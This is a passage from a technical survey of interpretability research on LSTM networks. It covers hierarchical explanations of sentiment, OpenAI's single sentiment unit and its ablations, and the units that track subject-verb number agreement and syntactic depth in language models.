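Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course to pick the more accurate of two networks from explanations of their predictions. The worse network was a copy of the better one with a quarter of its weights scrambled, which lowered its accuracy on SST from 85.8 to 79.8 per cent. The students did better than chance with the hierarchies and with plain contextual decomposition, but not with integrated gradients or leave-one-out. The difference between the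 hierarchies and plain contextual decomposition was not significant, so the study gives no clear evidence that the hierarchy itself helped with text. The students ranked the hierarchies highest for making them trust a prediction, but people can trust an explanation that doesn't reflect how the network made its prediction.

These hierarchies look like the trees that linguists draw, so Zhang and Nie tested the resemblance. They trained LSTMs with 50 and 500 units on SST and used a simplified version of the procedure to build trees for all sentences of fewer than 20 words. They then compared these trees with the output of a standard grammatical parser, using the Jaccard index, the share of groupings that two trees have in common.

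| Trees compared with the parser's or with a fixed shape | Parser's trees | Always branching left | Always branching right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 27.6 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| From the LSTM with 50 units | 29.7 | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| From the LSTM with 500 units | 30.2 | 33.7 | 32.5 |

The LSTMs' trees were only two or three points closer to the parser's than random trees were, and closer to a tree that simply branches left. Zhang and Nie then trained networks that combine words in the order a tree prescribes. The better type of network labelled 78.1 per cent of whole sentences correctly with the parser's trees, but only 63.3 and 58.0 per cent with the LSTMs' trees. Those two figures are far below the original LSTMs' accuracy, so the trees don't seem to capture how the LSTMs reached their answers.

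This is weak evidence about grammar in LSTMs generally. The procedure starts from emotionally loaded words and grows outwards, which is a strange way to parse a sentence, and the step that converts the result into two-way branches may itself favour left-branching trees. Zhang and Nie also note that what matters for sentiment need not follow syntax, and they suggest using a task that requires grammatical judgement.

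A language model gave a different result. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used contextual decomposition to measure how strongly two words $A$ and $B$ interact:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

Each $h$ is the part of the hidden state due to the words in its subscript. If the words contribute independently, the measure is zero. Nearby words interact more regardless of grammar, so Saphra and Lopez compared pairs that were equally far apart in the sentence. Interaction still tended to fall as the grammatical distance (the number of links between the words in a parsed sentence) grew. The pattern was clearest for words further apart. The two studies differ in task and measure, but the contrast fits what Qian and colleagues found about parts of speech in the two kinds of network.

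### Interactions in a known grammar

Nobody knows which interactions an LSTM should have for real sentences, so Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained LSTMs with 20 units on artificial languages until they made no mistakes. In one language, a string is valid if its brackets match, so a network that always answers correctly must in some way relate each bracket to its partner. Jumelet and Zuidema scored interaction methods by how highly they ranked the true partner among all possible partners. A score of 1 means the true partner always ranked first, and about 0.5 is chance.

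The methods they tested replace symbols with something else, and the scores depended heavily on the replacement. The method that removes a pair of brackets and measures the change in output scored 0.684 when zeros replaced the brackets and 1.000 when brackets of the other type did. Some methods did poorly with every replacement they tried, including Archipelago, which scored between 0.250 and 0.554. The best choice for brackets did not carry over to natural language, where zeros were among the better replacements in a transformer trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable.

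Jumelet and Zuidema left out contextual decomposition because, they said, its extensions allow only adjacent groups of words to interact. That is true of Singh and colleagues' hierarchies, but Saphra and Lopez's measure, which Jumelet and Zuidema also cite, handles separated words. Running that measure on the bracket networks would be a fairer test of contextual decomposition than agreement with a linear classifier, because the measure needs no replacement symbols and the correct pairs are known.

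## A single unit that tracks sentiment, 2017 to 2019

Karpathy and colleagues found units that track properties a short program could detect, such as an open quotation or the length of a line, but no simple marker in the text shows sentiment. In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model trained on product reviews had one unit whose value could sort film reviews into positive and negative almost as well as all the model's units together. The model had learned only to predict the next byte, without sentiment labels.

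They found the unit by accident, while testing whether a large language model would learn a summary of a text that a very simple classifier could use.

### A larger network with multiplicative gates

The training text was 82 million Amazon reviews, or about 38 billion bytes (a byte of English text is nearly always one character). The network had a single layer of 4,096 units and about 80 million weights, roughly sixty times as many as Karpathy and colleagues' largest network. One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct byte was about 0.46.

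The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced. In a standard LSTM, the current character and the previous hidden state enter each gate as a sum. The multiplicative version first combines them in an intermediate vector:

$$m_t = (W_m x_t) \odot (U_m h_{t-1})$$

It then uses $m_t$ in place of $h_{t-1}$ in the candidate and all three gates. The forget gate, for example, becomes $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f m_t)$. The cell state and hidden state still follow the usual equations. Each character has its own set of factors that rescale the previous state before it reaches the gates. The matrix $U_m$ adds a fifth recurrent matrix to the usual four, so the network has 1.25 times as many recurrent weights as a standard LSTM of the same size.

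Krause and colleagues argued that this design helps a network recover from an unexpected character. On text that was mostly English prose and mark-up, their network's loss one step after such a character was 2.26 bits, compared with 2.48 for a two-layer standard LSTM. That gap is twice as large as the gap in overall loss, which was 1.42 bits for their network and 1.53 for the standard LSTM. Radford and colleagues chose the design because it trained faster than a standard LSTM in the settings they tried.

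### How a penalised classifier picked out one unit

To classify a review, they ran the trained network over it and took the cell state after the last byte. They applied tanh to each of its 4,096 coordinates and trained a logistic regression on the results:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{4096} w_k \tanh(c_{T,k})\Big)$$

Training minimised the usual loss plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_k |w_k|$, which sets the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself.

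The L1 penalty favours putting a large weight on one unit. Suppose that one unit differs by 1 between positive and negative reviews, that each of 100 other units differs by 0.1, and that the classifier's total must differ by 2. The classifier can give the single unit a weight of 2 or each of the 100 units a weight of 0.2. The L1 penalty is proportional to 2 in the first case and 20 in the second. The other common penalty, on squared weights, is proportional to 4 in both cases (2² = 4 and 100 × 0.2² = 4). A large weight on one unit under an L1 penalty is therefore no evidence that the other units lack the information.

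The unit's accuracy by itself doesn't depend on the penalty. Radford and colleagues measured it on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, where the unit's final values formed two clearly separated peaks:

| Classifier on IMDB | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earlier linear classifier on n-grams up to trigrams | 91.87% |
| A threshold on the sentiment unit | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
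| Best earlier result, which also used unlabelled reviews | 94.09% |

They concluded that this one number contains almost all the model's information about sentiment. But adding the other units would also improve accuracy very little if they contained the same information.

On SST, a classifier using all the units reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, against 90.2 for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. OpenAI reported that 11 labelled sentences were enough to match an earlier convolutional network and 232 were enough to match the 30-model system, although both of those systems were trained on all 6,920 labelled sentences. But with five grades of sentiment instead of two, the model scored 52.9 per cent, below the best result of 53.6.

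### The unit's value during a review

Radford and colleagues coloured each character in a review by the unit's value, as Karpathy and colleagues had done, and described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. They chose the six published examples at random from 100 high-contrast reviews, so the examples probably look clearer than typical ones.

The unit's value shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and also changes at the ends of sentences. OpenAI gives the example "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own. The second drop makes sense because "lost" could have been part of a compliment, as in "I got lost in the film".

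Rakesh Chada (2017) used the weights that OpenAI released for a blog post, *Sentiment Neuron*, and saw the same pattern in Yelp reviews, where the value typically changed most after a full stop. Isolated negative words such as "expensive" didn't turn a positive value negative. Chada also showed failures. One review opened with sarcasm, for which the unit's value was positive, and ended by praising a different restaurant. In another, the value stayed positive throughout despite clear complaints, for no apparent reason.

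### Generating text with the unit held fixed

Like any probe, this classifier may find sentiment in a unit that the language model does not use. The risk is greater here because the classifier reads the cell state, not the hidden state. Radford and colleagues therefore tested the unit's effect directly by holding its hidden state at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews one byte at a time.

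Radford and colleagues published five random samples for each setting. The samples at +1 were almost entirely favourable, including one that began "Best hammock ever!". Those at −1 all contained complaints, but some also contained praise. In one, an item was great but hard to attach to a crib, and in another, a product was both great and broken. The researchers suggested that this may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

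The experiment is good evidence that the unit influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence of how large that influence is in normal operation. A hidden state can approach +1 or −1 but never reach either, and holding it there for a whole review is far from anything that happens in training. Ten samples are also too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and Radford and colleagues did not report fixing other units. Chada fixed unit 801, which also has a large weight in the classifier, at −1, and the model wrote "This is the greatest movie ever!". This hints that a second unit has some control over sentiment, but a model trained on mostly favourable reviews could easily have written that sentence anyway.

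Later work reused the method. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes the same +1 and −1 settings as a way to make fake reviews match a chosen sentiment. *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021) trained a multiplicative LSTM on symbolic music, used logistic regression to find several units related to sentiment, and adjusted those units to control the sentiment of the output. Listeners in a user study agreed that the system could produce positive and negative music, though they found the negative pieces more ambiguous.

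### More labels hardly help on Yelp

On the Yelp polarity data, Radford and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled reviews. Using about 10,000 times as many labels raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22 per cent, slightly below the linear n-gram classifier's.

The sentiment unit probably explains why the curve is so flat. If one number already separates most reviews, a classifier needs only a few labels to learn which unit to use, which sign means "positive" and where to put the threshold. Chada set the threshold at zero without fitting anything and got about 93.67 per cent on Yelp, against 94.86 per cent for a classifier trained on all the units. (He called this unsupervised, but he had used labelled Yelp reviews to identify the unit.)

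The reason accuracy stopped near 95 per cent is less clear. Radford and colleagues offered three possible explanations. A model trained on product reviews may be insensitive to things that matter in reviews of businesses, such as hospitality and location. A linear classifier on a fixed representation can't keep improving the way a network trained for the task can. And because the model works byte by byte, its final state may reflect the last few sentences more than the whole document. They did not test these explanations separately. Chada compared the lengths of the Yelp reviews that the unit classified correctly and incorrectly and found nearly identical distributions. This is some evidence against the third explanation, although the last sentences of a long review can also repeat its overall opinion.

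### Removing the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a classifier needs the sentiment unit. Using OpenAI's released weights, they trained classifiers on all 4,096 units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on the other 4,095. Besides SST and IMDB, they used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and short customer reviews from Amazon:

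| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The 2017 paper gave the single unit's accuracy only on IMDB, the dataset where the unit does best relative to the whole network. On the three sets of short texts, the unit is about three points worse than the network. On SST that means 39 per cent more mistakes, so "almost all the information" is too strong there. Long reviews tend to express their sentiment repeatedly, which may make one number sufficient.

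Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, the classifier got about two more test sentences right without it. Donnelly and Roegiest took this as a sign that the unit can make a classifier worse, but the difference is small. They also removed each of the other units in turn. The best resulting accuracy on SST was 92.15 per cent, about seven more sentences correct than with the full classifier, but the best of 4,096 attempts could easily be that much better by luck.

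Next, they removed units cumulatively, starting with those that had the highest weights. Accuracy was similar to the sentiment unit's when about 100 units were left, then dropped steeply. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each. Most of these were more accurate than the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about 24 of the random sets would have included the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain why most of the classifiers were more accurate.

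This shows that a lot of information about sentiment is available outside the unit, but it doesn't show that the unit is ordinary, because the comparison is between 100 numbers and one. If 100 units each indicated the right class 60 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 97 per cent of the time, even though each would be a weak predictor alone. Real units make overlapping mistakes, so voting would help less, but many weak units could still match one strong one. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a few other units that individually rivalled the sentiment unit, which more directly challenges the idea that it is special.

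The ablation removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's input but left the language model unchanged, so the unit still fed into the gates of all the other units at every step as the network read each review. Some of the information in those units may therefore have come from the sentiment unit. Holding the unit at zero during reading and then retraining the classifier on the other units would test this. Measuring how much worse the language model's predictions become under the same condition would show how much it relies on the unit. Neither paper reports these experiments.

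The two sets of results are compatible. Fixing the unit's value changes the text the model generates, so the model uses the unit, at least at extreme values. Sentiment can also be read from many other units, so it is not stored only in this one. A network that stores the same information in several places would produce both results. In such a network, the accuracy of one unit is a poor guide to how much would be lost without it.

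### Adding one word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested the suspicion that the final state gives too much weight to the end of a text. They added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example and kept the original labels. They compared the final cell state with the average of the cell states over the whole text, using all the units in both cases:

| Test set | Final state: unchanged | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added | Average state: unchanged | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added |
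|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76% | 52.17% | 72.16% | 88.03% | 89.13% | 89.02% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 57.22% | 59.52% | 82.97% | 82.88% | 83.63% |
| Amazon | 91.38% | 77.06% | 48.01% | 89.52% | 90.05% | 90.98% |
| IMDB, one word | 92.28% | 91.16% | 90.69% | 92.82% | 92.87% | 92.91% |
| IMDB, ten words | 92.28% | 50.30% | 53.17% | 92.82% | 89.73% | 92.68% |

Adding one word brought the final-state classifier close to guessing on SST but hardly affected the classifier that used the average state. However, averaging lowered accuracy on the unaltered short texts. Giving the classifier both kinds of state did not help much, as it still reached only 53.93 per cent accuracy on SST with "Wonderful" added.

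The result fits the description of the sentiment unit as estimating local sentiment. But the test involved all 4,096 units, so it doesn't show that the sentiment unit is easier to mislead than the rest. The unchanged labels are also debatable, because a person who read a favourable sentence followed by "Terrible" might well be unsure of the writer's opinion.

On IMDB, where the reviews are about ten times as long, it took ten extra words to mislead the classifier instead of one. The final state therefore seems to build up over a review, so that a longer text takes more words to reverse. If the state reflected only the last few words, one extra word should affect a long review as much as a short one. Another possible reason for the difference is that each dataset had its own classifier, and the one for IMDB may rely on different units.

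### Other training runs and other kinds of text

A unit found in one network could be an accident of that run. In a later version of their paper, Radford and colleagues trained a second model with the same settings apart from how they parameterised the weights, and its best single unit was slightly more accurate on IMDB than the original. Others also trained new models on Amazon reviews:

| Network | Test set | Best single unit | All units |
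|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | IMDB | 92.30% | 92.88% |
| Radford and colleagues' second model | IMDB | 92.42% | Not given |
| NVIDIA's multiplicative LSTM, 4,096 units | SST | 86.71% | 91.27% |
| Carvalho's standard LSTM, 2,048 units | SST | 80% | 84.8% |

The NVIDIA figures come from the documentation of its code, *sentiment discovery*, whose classifier used 107 of the 4,096 units. The standard LSTM comes from *concept neurons*, Carvalho's master's project at the University of Freiburg. Carvalho stopped training after about 65 million reviews. The result shows that a sentiment unit can form without the multiplicative design.

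The unit's position and sign vary between runs. It is number 2388 in OpenAI's model, 1285 in NVIDIA's and 981 in Carvalho's, where negative values indicate positive sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a strong unit with the opposite sign in a model they trained. One would expect this if training tends to store sentiment in a single unit but random starting weights determine which one.

Radford and colleagues could only guess why this happens. Sentiment should help the model predict the text of a review, so tracking it would be useful. They also suggested that the LSTM's gates, which act on each coordinate separately, encourage the network to represent a property in one unit. Keeping a value for a long time across 100 units would require 100 forget gates to stay near 1 at once, whereas keeping it in one unit requires only one. The standard LSTM has the same kind of gates, so Carvalho's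 result is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

The amount of training text also matters. Denk (2018), in *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis from the same department, trained LSTMs on 0.2, 2 and 20 million reviews. No sentiment unit formed with 0.2 million reviews, and results improved with more reviews and more units. The same procedure produced a very lopsided spam detector on emails and found no unit for happy or sad mood in song lyrics. The lyrics collection may have been too small, since it had only 57,650 lyrics and even 0.2 million reviews were too few for a sentiment unit.

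Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, cut the training time of the 4,096-unit model from a month to four hours by using 128 processors. Their runs suggest that better language models also hold better information about sentiment. In three of the runs that made one pass through the data with different training settings, accuracy on SST was 89.0 per cent at a loss of 1.110 bits per character, 75.2 per cent at 1.380 and 65.4 per cent at 1.476. A model with 8,192 units reached 93.8 per cent. Because Puri and colleagues classified with all the units, these figures don't show whether the larger network concentrated sentiment in one unit or spread it over more.

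## Units that carry grammatical number and sentence structure, 2016 to 2021

In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb is singular because of "boy", although "cars" is closer to it. An n-gram model given only "near the cars" would tend to predict "greet". A wider window helps only up to a point, since any number of words can come between a subject and its verb. To choose the right form every time, a model must in some way identify the subject, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Number agreement is also easy to score, because the model chooses between two forms of the same verb. It became the standard test of whether LSTMs learn grammar, and it led researchers to a small group of units that work together.

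### Agreement with and without special training

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM with 50 units on about 121,500 sentences from Wikipedia. Each sentence stopped just before a present-tense verb, and the network had to predict whether that verb was singular or plural. On 1.21 million other sentences, it was wrong 0.83 per cent of the time. But most of these sentences were easy. A second network that read only each sentence's common nouns, in order, was wrong 4.2 per cent of the time.

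The hard sentences contain attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cars" above. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate was 6.5 per cent for singular subjects and 5.4 per cent for plural ones, while the noun-only network's was 46.4 per cent. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6 per cent, and the noun-only networks did worse than chance. The full network must therefore have used words other than nouns, particularly function words such as "of" and "that". Its error rate was 9.9 per cent when an attractor was in a relative clause that began with a word like "that", but 25 per cent when the clause had no such word, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are".

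Linzen and colleagues also plotted the activity of all 50 units. In "the toys of the boy", one unit followed the grammatical number of "toys", the subject of the coming verb. In "the toys that the boy", it reset at "that" and followed "boy", the subject of the next verb. Another unit followed the most recent noun. In the longer phrase "the houses that the man from the office across the street", the effect of the reset faded, and the network predicted the wrong number.

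This network had learned from labels that gave the right answer. A language model of the same size did much worse, with an overall error rate of 6.78 per cent. Size didn't seem to be the main problem, because a Google language model with two layers of 8,192 units still got 28.5 per cent of sentences with one attractor wrong. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is not enough to learn agreement.

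Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, contradicted that conclusion with much smaller language models of 650 units per layer. On the same test sentences, their English model performed almost as well as the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly on agreement. They credited careful tuning but could not say which difference mattered most.

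They also dealt with a possible objection. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. They therefore took sentences from annotated text and replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, which produced nonsense such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". These are the percentages of correct choices in two of their four languages:

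| Model | Italian, original | Italian, nonsense | English, original | English, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model based on counts | 63.9 | 52.8 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| LSTM limited to five words | 81.8 | 78.0 | 70.2 | 58.2 |
| LSTM | 92.1 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| People | 94.5 | 88.4 | not tested | not tested |

The 5-gram model was near or below chance on nonsense sentences, so familiar word sequences can't explain the LSTM's results on them. Comparing the two LSTMs isolates the benefit of a longer context, which raised accuracy by 7.5 points on Italian nonsense sentences and 15.9 on English ones. The English figures are less reliable than the others because they come from only 41 original sentences of two grammatical types, each with nine nonsense versions. Russian had 442 original sentences, and the LSTM's accuracy on their nonsense versions was 88.8 per cent.

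### Shortcuts that give the right answer

Replacing words with nonsense removes clues from meaning but keeps the order of nouns and verbs. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes the rival explanation that the network applies the number of the sentence's first noun to every verb. This rule gives the correct verb in "the boy near the cars greets" without any grammar. A review, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), reports that LSTM language models give the first noun too much weight, even when it is not the head of the subject.

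Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, found signs of another shortcut. They took networks trained directly on verb number and tested them on phrases such as "the lion that the tigers ate". The verb after "tigers" must be plural, and the verb after "ate" must be singular to agree with "lion". When they lengthened the clause to "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate", the networks made more errors before "ate" and fewer after it, as expected if they treat relative clauses as short and return to the first subject after a few words. The fading reset in the 50-unit network looks like the same problem.

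People were slightly less likely to choose the wrong verb when the attractor was in a relative clause than when it was in a phrase such as "from the popular rock singers". The networks made far more errors with relative clauses than with such phrases, and their error rates were 24 to 30 per cent in the worst condition. A second attractor also increased the networks' error rates but had no clear effect on people's.

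The networks' near-human accuracy did not explain how they chose a verb, so the next step was to look for the units responsible.

### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined the English model that Gulordava and colleagues had released. The model has two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and it was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They generated seven sets of simple sentences from short word lists, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. For each sentence, they checked whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then repeated the test for each of the 1,300 units with that unit set to zero.

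Two units in the second layer stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "small loss" means less than 10 per cent:

| Example | Full network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | small loss |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | small loss | 48.0 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | 54.0 | small loss |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | small loss | 63.7 |
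| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | small loss | 39.9 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | small loss | 78.3 |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | 82.0 | small loss |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | small loss | 79.2 |

Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy only on sentences with singular subjects, and removing unit 776 lowered it only on those with plural subjects, so Lakretz and colleagues called them the singular unit and the plural unit. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance when the two nouns differed in number. The network still handled sentences such as "the boy greets" and "the boy most probably greets" when either the singular or the plural unit was removed.

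This is stronger evidence than the ablation of the sentiment unit, because the researchers changed the language model itself and not just the input of a classifier. But the sentences in all seven sets begin with the subject, so a network that copied the number of the first noun would get every one of them right. This ablation shows where the model keeps the number but not how it picks the noun.

### A number unit, word by word

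To be useful here, a unit must take in the subject's number, hold it while the network reads the other noun, and deliver it when the network predicts the verb. The gates make this possible. The following example uses invented numbers for the singular unit, with a cell state of zero before "boy":

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
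| near | 0.98 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −1.20 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −1.17 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −1.13 |

At "boy", the forget gate is almost shut, which would clear any earlier value, and the open input gate lets in a negative value that stands for "singular". From then on the forget gate stays near 1. At "cars", the candidate is strongly positive, but the input gate lets in only 2 per cent of it. If both gates had the same values at "cars" as at "boy", the cell state would change to about +0.80 and the cell would lose the information that the subject is singular.

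The network predicts the verb right after reading "cars", so the output gate must be open then. If the gate's value is 0.95, the unit's hidden state is 0.95 × tanh(−1.13), or about −0.77. Suppose the output layer gives this unit a weight of −1 for "greets" and +1 for "greet". The unit then adds 0.77 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.77 from the score of "greet", which by itself makes the singular form about 4.7 times as likely as the plural.

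The gates and cell states that Lakretz and colleagues recorded closely follow this pattern. The plural unit mirrors the singular one: it opens its input gate for plural subjects and also stores its number as a negative value. The weights from each unit to the output layer separate singular from plural verbs, and their signs match this coding.

The one departure from the ideal pattern is that the input gate stays partly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number and the first doesn't show whether a second will follow. The extra write also lets the cell store a value larger in magnitude. A single write to an empty cell can't take it below −1, because the input gate and the candidate are both smaller than 1 in magnitude, but the measured cell state was below −1 just before the verb.

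### Ten units that follow the last noun

The model still got agreement right in "the boy greets" after losing either number unit, so it must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the subject's number from all the other units when the network read the subject. They then applied the same probe at later words, using only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number.

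They scored the probe by how often it ranked a plural case above a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means always the wrong way round. The score stayed fairly high for a few words, then fell to 0 around the second noun, where the probe's output followed the number of "cars" instead of "boy". Without any information about number, it would have scored 0.5. A probe on either of the two number units remained accurate throughout.

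Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units in the second layer. Each encodes the grammatical number of the last noun, as a nearest-noun rule would. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easier sentences more than ablating random groups of ten did. The model therefore combines something close to an n-gram rule with a separate memory for harder sentences. The two can conflict. Even when the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always had the right number, and the researchers suggested that the short-range units may have outweighed them.

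*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) studied the same model and sentences with a different method. It measured how strongly the subject's number affects the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, then divided that effect among the routes it can take through the gates and states. "The boy near the cars" has 6,946 routes, even when each gate or state is treated as a whole. One route carried the largest share of the positive effect, about 10 per cent for singular subjects and 5 per cent for plural ones. On this route, the subject's number enters the second layer's cell state and stays there from word to word until the verb. Units 776 and 988 contributed most to it.

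This agreement between two methods is good evidence that the units matter, but Lu and colleagues disagreed with the earlier account of what each one does. They found that both units influenced the verb whether the subject was singular or plural, and also when the verb came directly after the subject. They suggested that zero may not be a neutral value for every unit. The gate pattern makes this plausible. If the singular unit writes almost nothing to its cell state for a plural subject, the state stays near zero, and setting it to zero changes little. But the output layer can still use a value near zero as a sign that the subject was not singular. The names "singular unit" and "plural unit" may therefore partly reflect the choice to ablate units by setting them to zero.

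Lu and colleagues also found that an attractor acts along the same main route as the subject, but more weakly and in the opposite direction. When they replaced the values on the attractor's route with averages, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", across all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, rose from 87 to 93 per cent. Doing the same to the subject's route lowered accuracy to 51 per cent. Some of the interference therefore seems to pass through the long-range units. Those units could still keep the right sign, since an attractor could weaken their signal without reversing it.

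### Unit 1150 and the control of the gates

A unit that opens its input gate at "boy" and shuts it at "cars" needs information about the sentence. To find the source of that information, Lakretz and colleagues tested which units encode syntactic depth, the number of grammatical phrases still open at a given word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are", where the long subject has ended.

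They trained a linear regression to predict depth from the hidden states of all the units. Later words in a sentence tend to be deeper, so the regression used 4,033 word positions chosen so that depth and position were unrelated. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in depth on test data. To test whether the model uses this information, they ablated as a group the few units with unusually large regression weights. In most of the sets with an intervening noun, this reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating random groups of the same size.

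One of these units, number 1150, had an easily interpreted pattern. Its cell state rises at the subject, stays high until the main verb and drops immediately afterwards, whether two adverbs or a phrase like "near the cars" separates the subject from the verb. In sentences with a relative clause, it stays high past the clause's verb and drops only after the main one. The drop therefore can't depend on a fixed word count or be triggered by the first verb. A network that gave every verb the number of the first noun would not need this signal.

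Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues compared its weights with all the others that enter the same gates, after scaling each weight by the highest activity of the unit it comes from:

| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 standard deviations above average | 11.2 above |
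| Input gate | 16.2 standard deviations below average | 7.2 below |

While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values and take in no new ones. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, the same weights push the gates the other way, so the number units can store the number of another subject. The two number units also tend to suppress each other, which would help the model avoid signalling singular and plural at once.

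The weights convincingly support the account of how the three units work together, but Lakretz and colleagues did not report cutting the connections from unit 1150 to see whether the number units then failed. Their ablations suggest that unit 1150 does not control the gates alone. They set every unit to zero in turn, including 1150, and only the two number units had an exceptional effect. If unit 1150 alone kept the gates in position, zeroing it should have been about as damaging as zeroing a number unit. Probably either other units supply part of the signal or biases help keep the gates in position.

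Lakretz and colleagues concluded that shortcuts cannot entirely explain how this model handles agreement, and that it had learned to use sentence structure to some extent. Unit 1150 supports that conclusion, but the researchers could not interpret the dynamics of the other syntax units and found no clear connections between them and the number units, so most of what the regression found about depth remains unexplained.

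Even if these networks use structure, they need not learn it as people do. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) found that recurrent networks also learn agreement in sentence structures that occur in no natural language and that people struggle to process. This is compatible with the findings about unit 1150, but it makes a network's success on English weaker evidence that it has learned a human kind of grammar, because the network would apparently have learned quite different rules from different text.

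### A unit for the ends of words

In a character-level model, even the boundaries of words are something to learn. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM with 256 units on 7 million characters of Wikipedia. They listed the five contexts that activated each unit most strongly, much as Kádár and colleagues had done, and found recognisable patterns in about 40 units. (The "indicatements" of the title is a word that the model made up.)

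One unit peaks at the ends of words. It also peaks inside longer words where a shorter one could end, such as after "it" in "its" and "according" in "accordingly". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez think the unit is more likely to mark the end of a familiar sequence, which may or may not be the end of a word, than to predict a space. Its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability that the model gave to a space as the next character.

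They then trained a second network on the model's internal states to divide words into meaningful parts, such as "drink" and "ing". The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are real with the share of real boundaries found, depended heavily on the type of boundary:

| Type of boundary | Example | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual end of a word | after "drinking" | 90.9 |
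| Inside a word, where a shorter word could end | drink + ing | 68.9 |
| Inside a word, where no word could end | dis + like | 27.6 |

The model seems to have learned about parts of words mainly from whole words. This explains some of its mistakes, such as dividing "antenna" into "ant" and "enna". Context also matters, since the second network did not separate "in" from "intensely" after "the Himalayan regions of", perhaps because "regions of in" would be ungrammatical.

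The evidence for the word unit is weaker than for the number units. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did not ablate it, and the second network used the whole hidden state, so its results don't depend on this one unit. They called themselves lucky to have found such a readable unit and warned that another model might not have one, even if it had the same design but a different random start.

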